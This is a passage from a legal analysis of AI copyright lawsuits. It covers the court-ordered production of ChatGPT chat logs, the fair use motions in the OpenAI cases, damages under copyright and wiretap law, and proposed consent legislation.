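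She took users' privacy seriously but thought the safeguards were enough. She relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). That order lets only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts see the chats, and forbids them to disclose the material or use it commercially. Ryan Kriger, a former FTC privacy lawyer, said he could not imagine the lawyers trying to identify users (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025)).

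Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had cited an appeals court decision about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest in chats weaker because users had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. As a district judge, Stein could overturn this kind of order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

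OpenAI's best argument was that the plaintiffs did not need to read every chat. A keyword search could have found most verbatim copies, and labels could have shown how many users wanted recipes or computer code. But a search for exact phrases would miss close paraphrases, and using OpenAI's labels would have meant relying on the company to classify the evidence. Letting the plaintiffs read a smaller random sample and search the rest might have protected users better without relying on OpenAI's labels.

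OpenAI also said that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The comparison is imperfect because Google doesn't write its users' email, whereas ChatGPT wrote half of each conversation, and the publishers say those replies infringed their copyright. OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment was fairer, since Wang had refused to make *The Times* produce its own chat logs. But *The Times* had claimed a reporters' privilege for those logs, and most ChatGPT users have no comparable privilege.

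### What followed in 2026

OpenAI had delivered the chats in December, but with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per chat. At a January hearing, Wang called the data "unusable." OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, and to work out with the plaintiffs how to de-identify them and protect users' privacy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. They may therefore contain more text that the models had memorized than later logs do. They include no examples of ChatGPT retrieving articles from the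 web, so the sample of 20 million remains the main evidence of that.

The publishers say the smaller sample is no longer representative. In their July motion, they allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the May 2025 order and that, because of deletions and processing errors, it replaced about 10% of the chats they had selected. They also allege that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million chats and removed identifying details by June 2023, but told the court that preparing a much smaller sample would be slow and expensive. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically.

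OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and built their motion on routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had told the publishers in May that the 78 million chats had been available on the inspection machines since April 2025. If so, the publishers had access to the collection for a year while OpenAI argued in court against producing it. That would weaken both the publishers' claim that OpenAI hid the data and OpenAI's claim that disclosure would harm its users.

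### How evidence differs from training

Turning off training does not keep a user's chats out of a lawsuit. If the woman switches off training and types her paragraph about the stroke, OpenAI still stores it, and a court can order the company to hand it over without her consent. Most chatbot privacy policies warn that the company may share data to meet legal obligations, and even the GDPR allows for legal demands.

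The two uses also carry different risks. In discovery, a lawyer or expert might read her paragraph with the names removed, but the protective order bars them from repeating it or building a product from it. In training, perhaps nobody reads it, but it can influence a model that millions of people use, and there is a small chance the model will repeat it to one of them. A court can order the experts to destroy their copies when the case ends, but removing one paragraph's influence from a trained model is much harder.

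Producing chats under a court order would not normally break a promise not to train on them, because the recipients are examining what ChatGPT wrote rather than training on it. If a plaintiffs' expert used the chats to train a commercial model, that would violate the protective order, regardless of what users had agreed to with OpenAI. Users can keep a conversation out of both training and litigation only if the developer does not store it, an option few consumer products offer.

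## How the distinction affects the pending copyright cases

Almost every copyright suit against an AI developer concerns works that the developer copied from elsewhere, not conversations with its own users. But both sides in the OpenAI litigation use chat logs as evidence, and developers get permission from users, which raises the question of why they don't get it from authors.

### Who is suing

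ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 138 US suits on August 29, 2026. The same site had counted 46 at the end of June 2025 and 65 that December. The total includes suits that plaintiffs dropped or settled, so fewer than 138 are still pending. A few of the 138 are not about infringement, such as Google's case against SerpApi and what appear to be shareholder suits against executives of Microsoft and Nvidia.

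Book authors have sued most of the large developers, often over their use of shadow libraries. News publishers have mainly sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Record labels and music publishers are suing Anthropic and the music generators Suno and Udio, and Disney is suing the image generator Midjourney. YouTube creators have sued several companies, and their case against Nvidia relies only on the ban on circumventing access controls.

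Few plaintiffs on this list are suing a company over material they gave it as users. *Pierce v. Photobucket* is an exception, since the plaintiffs had uploaded their photos to Photobucket.

### The motions before Judge Stein

Judge Stein handles the consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked him to rule without a trial that training on the authors' books was fair use. OpenAI's second motion, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), makes the same request for news articles. Microsoft filed its own motion, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The authors, filing as Class Plaintiffs (2026), asked for the opposite ruling on 194 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R. R. Martin. The news publishers have also opposed a fair use ruling, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight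 OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The last briefs were due on November 6, under the schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Stein had not ruled by November 2, when Rijo reported on the case.

The authors want Stein to assess OpenAI's downloads from LibGen separately from the training, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*. OpenAI wants him to treat them as one use, as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey*. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI on training. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the statement is only advisory and appears to be the government's first filing in these cases.

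The Department's reasoning could also help the authors. The Department argues that courts should judge training separately from what ChatGPT later writes, so that competition from AI-written books doesn't count against the training. But if a court must judge each use separately, the authors can argue that it must also judge the downloads separately, and the Department does not defend the downloads. The Department also rejects the US Copyright Office's view of market dilution, so two parts of the federal government disagree about it.

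The authors suing OpenAI offer evidence of dilution, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not. They cite research that found books without AI-generated text sold worse as a group once books with it reached the top of the market. OpenAI's economist compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of books OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference. The choice of plaintiffs favors OpenAI, because Chhabria thought dilution was least likely to hurt writers whom readers seek out by name, and these plaintiffs are some of the best-known novelists in the world.

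OpenAI also relies on the chat logs it tried to withhold. Its expert searched replies from the sample of 20 million chats and found 14 passages that matched the authors' books exactly or almost exactly. All but two had 32 words or fewer. In the news cases, he found 24 verbatim matches in the 20 million chats, which OpenAI presents as a rate of 0.00012%.

That percentage is less informative than it looks, because most people in the sample were not asking about the news. The publishers once estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats were directly related to their content, and 24 matches would be roughly 2% to 12% of those. The short length of the matches is a better argument for OpenAI, since hardly anyone would cancel a newspaper subscription because ChatGPT repeated one sentence.

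Outside parties have filed briefs too. The Copyright Alliance argues that a strong market for training licenses already exists and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag supports neither side in his brief (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026) but considers the training highly transformative. He treats dilution as a collective harm that individual authors' rights are poorly suited to address. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supports neither side. Rijo reports that it considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

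### If developers can ask users, can they ask authors?

OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. Its consumer terms give it permission to train on their chats unless they opt out. One might argue that if OpenAI can get permission from that many people, it can also get permission from authors, many of whom have publishers or agents who sell rights for a living. On this view, Stein should count the license fees that OpenAI avoided as market harm.

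This is original analysis. The authors do not mention users' permission in their motion, and no court considered it in the main fair use rulings. The authors rely instead on deals between developers and rights holders. They count more than 120 public licenses and say that AI companies have committed well over $1 billion to pay for books. That sum includes payments for past use, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement alone would account for it, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would pay voluntarily.

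The authors have better support in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). In that case, the federal appeals court for New York held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center sold licenses for such copying. The class plaintiffs point out that the same organization now offers AI licenses.

The best objection is that users come to the developer, whereas a blogger may have no contact with OpenAI. OpenAI argues that negotiating a license for any one work would cost far more than the value the work adds to a dataset of up to tens of trillions of tokens. Sag calls licensing at the scale of the internet "impossible." The Justice Department takes no position on whether such licensing is feasible, but warns that only the largest companies might be able to afford the fees.

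Users' permission is also rather weak, since many never notice the setting. The closest equivalent for authors would be Europe's opt-out, not a negotiated license. The comparison with users therefore helps bestselling novelists and the owners of large news archives, whom a developer can easily find, much more than the writers of ordinary web pages.

### Could chats and licensed works have replaced scraped ones?

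In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court said that copying may be justified if it is "reasonably necessary" for the new purpose. The authors say that OpenAI and Microsoft have admitted they could have built a working model without these books, and they name public-domain writing as an alternative. A plaintiff could add licensed works and users' conversations as alternatives, but the authors do not mention conversations, and this argument is also this report's own analysis.

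There may be enough chats to make the idea plausible. OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations. If 20 billion of them each contained 200 tokens typed by the user, which is only a guess, they would hold 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI says a useful model needs between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of tokens.

This argument has a serious timing problem. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so it had no ChatGPT conversations to use for the earliest models in the case. It had plenty by the time it released GPT-4o in 2024, but ChatGPT wrote much of the text in those conversations, and it had learned to write partly from scraped works. The users' own messages are largely short requests, which would not teach a model to write a history of Rome.

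Licensed books and articles are a more realistic substitute. But OpenAI signed its deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, both on the Copyright Alliance's list, in 2023, which was also too late for the first models.

The authors also ask whether OpenAI needed their particular books, while OpenAI argues that it needed a very large and varied collection. The authors' test is too strict, because no single book is ever necessary to a collection of millions. Google's book search would have failed that test, yet the New York appeals court approved it. In *ROSS*, the Third Circuit did count it against the company that it could have managed without the headnotes, but ROSS had free court opinions to use instead.

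If a court accepted chats as a substitute for books, developers would have a reason to train on more chats, which would benefit authors at the expense of users' privacy.

### Does permission matter to fair use at all?

The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to license Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman," was refused, and recorded a parody anyway. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court did not hold the request against the group, because if a use is fair, "no permission need be sought or granted." OpenAI quotes that passage to oppose the authors' claim for lost license fees, and calls the claim circular. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected similar claims.

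OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to its users, but it extends to them easily. A developer that asks users for permission does not concede that it must also ask authors, because privacy, contract and consumer law may restrict what it does with chats even when copyright law does not.

The authors' best answer is that the passage applies only once a court has found the use fair. Before then, the court can weigh the availability of a license, as it was weighed in *Texaco*. OpenAI replies with *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which the same appeals court let a publisher reprint small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a book about the band. The court held that copyright owners cannot claim lost fees from a transformative market. Stein's view of how transformative the training was may therefore settle the matter. The comparison with users is nearly irrelevant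 if he agrees with OpenAI, but otherwise gives the authors modest support.

OpenAI does rely on permission for a different kind of copying, which happens when ChatGPT fetches a news article to answer a question. OpenAI argues that it has an implied license from any publisher that knew how to block its bot and did not. It says *The New York Times* waited nearly a year to block the bot. Similarly, under the default setting for chats, not opting out counts as agreement.

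Publishers may find this argument hard to accept, since OpenAI also persuaded Stein that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention. The two positions are compatible, because the absence of a block can suggest permission even if ignoring a block is not circumvention. But the permission argument covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the bot, and OpenAI does not use it to defend training.

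### What each claim is worth

The same act of copying can be worth thousands of dollars or almost nothing, depending on which law applies.

| Claim | Sum available | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, registered in time | $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if willful | Fair use |
| Copyright, not registered in time | Actual loss and the developer's related profits | Fair use, and proving any loss |
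| Federal wiretap law | Actual loss and profits, or $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greatest | One party's consent is usually enough |
| California wiretap law | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if greater | Someone must intercept or record the message |

Suppose a novelist registered her book when it came out, and a developer took it from a shadow library to train seven models. If the fair use defense fails, a court can award her $750 or more, up to $150,000 if the developer acted willfully. The award is per work, not per copy, so training seven models does not multiply it.

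Suppose the woman from the earlier examples typed her 150-word paragraph about her brother's stroke into a chatbot with training switched off, and the developer trained on it anyway. She had not registered the paragraph, so she cannot get statutory damages. Anthropic's settlement paid about $3,000 per book, or 3 cents a word for a 100,000-word novel. At that rate, her paragraph would be worth about $4.50, far less than it would cost her to file the suit.

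Wiretap law changes the result only if a third party received the user's paragraph while she was sending it. If tracking code passed it to an advertising company, she could seek $5,000 under California law and $10,000 under federal law, although the developer's consent might defeat the federal claim.

At a fixed $5,000 each, a class of 300,000 Californians would be owed $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic agreed to pay for about 482,000 books.

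Registration also matters to people whose published work was scraped. One proposed class in *Denial v. OpenAI*, a suit before Stein, consists of people whose writing was not registered. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, their claims include breach of contract, unjust enrichment and violations of computer access laws, but not copyright infringement. The owner of an unregistered blog post therefore has much the same difficulty as a chatbot user, even though the post was public.

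### Bills that would require consent for both

In July 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue a company that uses their personal data or copyrighted works without their "express, prior consent," including to train AI. The bill would cover both registered and unregistered copyrighted works. A successful plaintiff could recover the greatest of her actual loss, three times the company's profits from the use, or $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep these claims out of court.

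Under this bill, a company would need the woman's prior consent to train on either her blog post or her chat. A training setting that was on by default would probably not count as express consent. Her minimum award for the chat would rise from $4.50 to $1,000. Her brother could also sue, because the medical details are his personal data. Fair use would probably not defeat either claim, since the bill creates a separate right to sue.

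Developers could comply with the bill much more easily for chats than for scraped pages. A developer can clearly ask each of its users for consent, but it cannot easily find the author of every page in Common Crawl. Companies that already have billions of users, such as Google and Meta, could collect consent through their own apps, while a startup would have to buy data or do without it. The Justice Department's concern that license fees would favor the largest companies applies here too.

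The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which seems unlikely. The Trump administration maintains that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. According to the US Department of Justice, its March 2026 policy framework encourages Congress to consider collective licensing without deciding when a developer needs a license.

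Other bills treat the two kinds of data separately. The AI CONSENT Act, introduced in 2024, would have required companies to get consumers' consent before training on their data, but it lapsed with the previous Congress. The TRAIN Act, reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. A chatbot user who suspected that a developer had trained on her conversations could do the same only if she could claim copyright in what she had typed.
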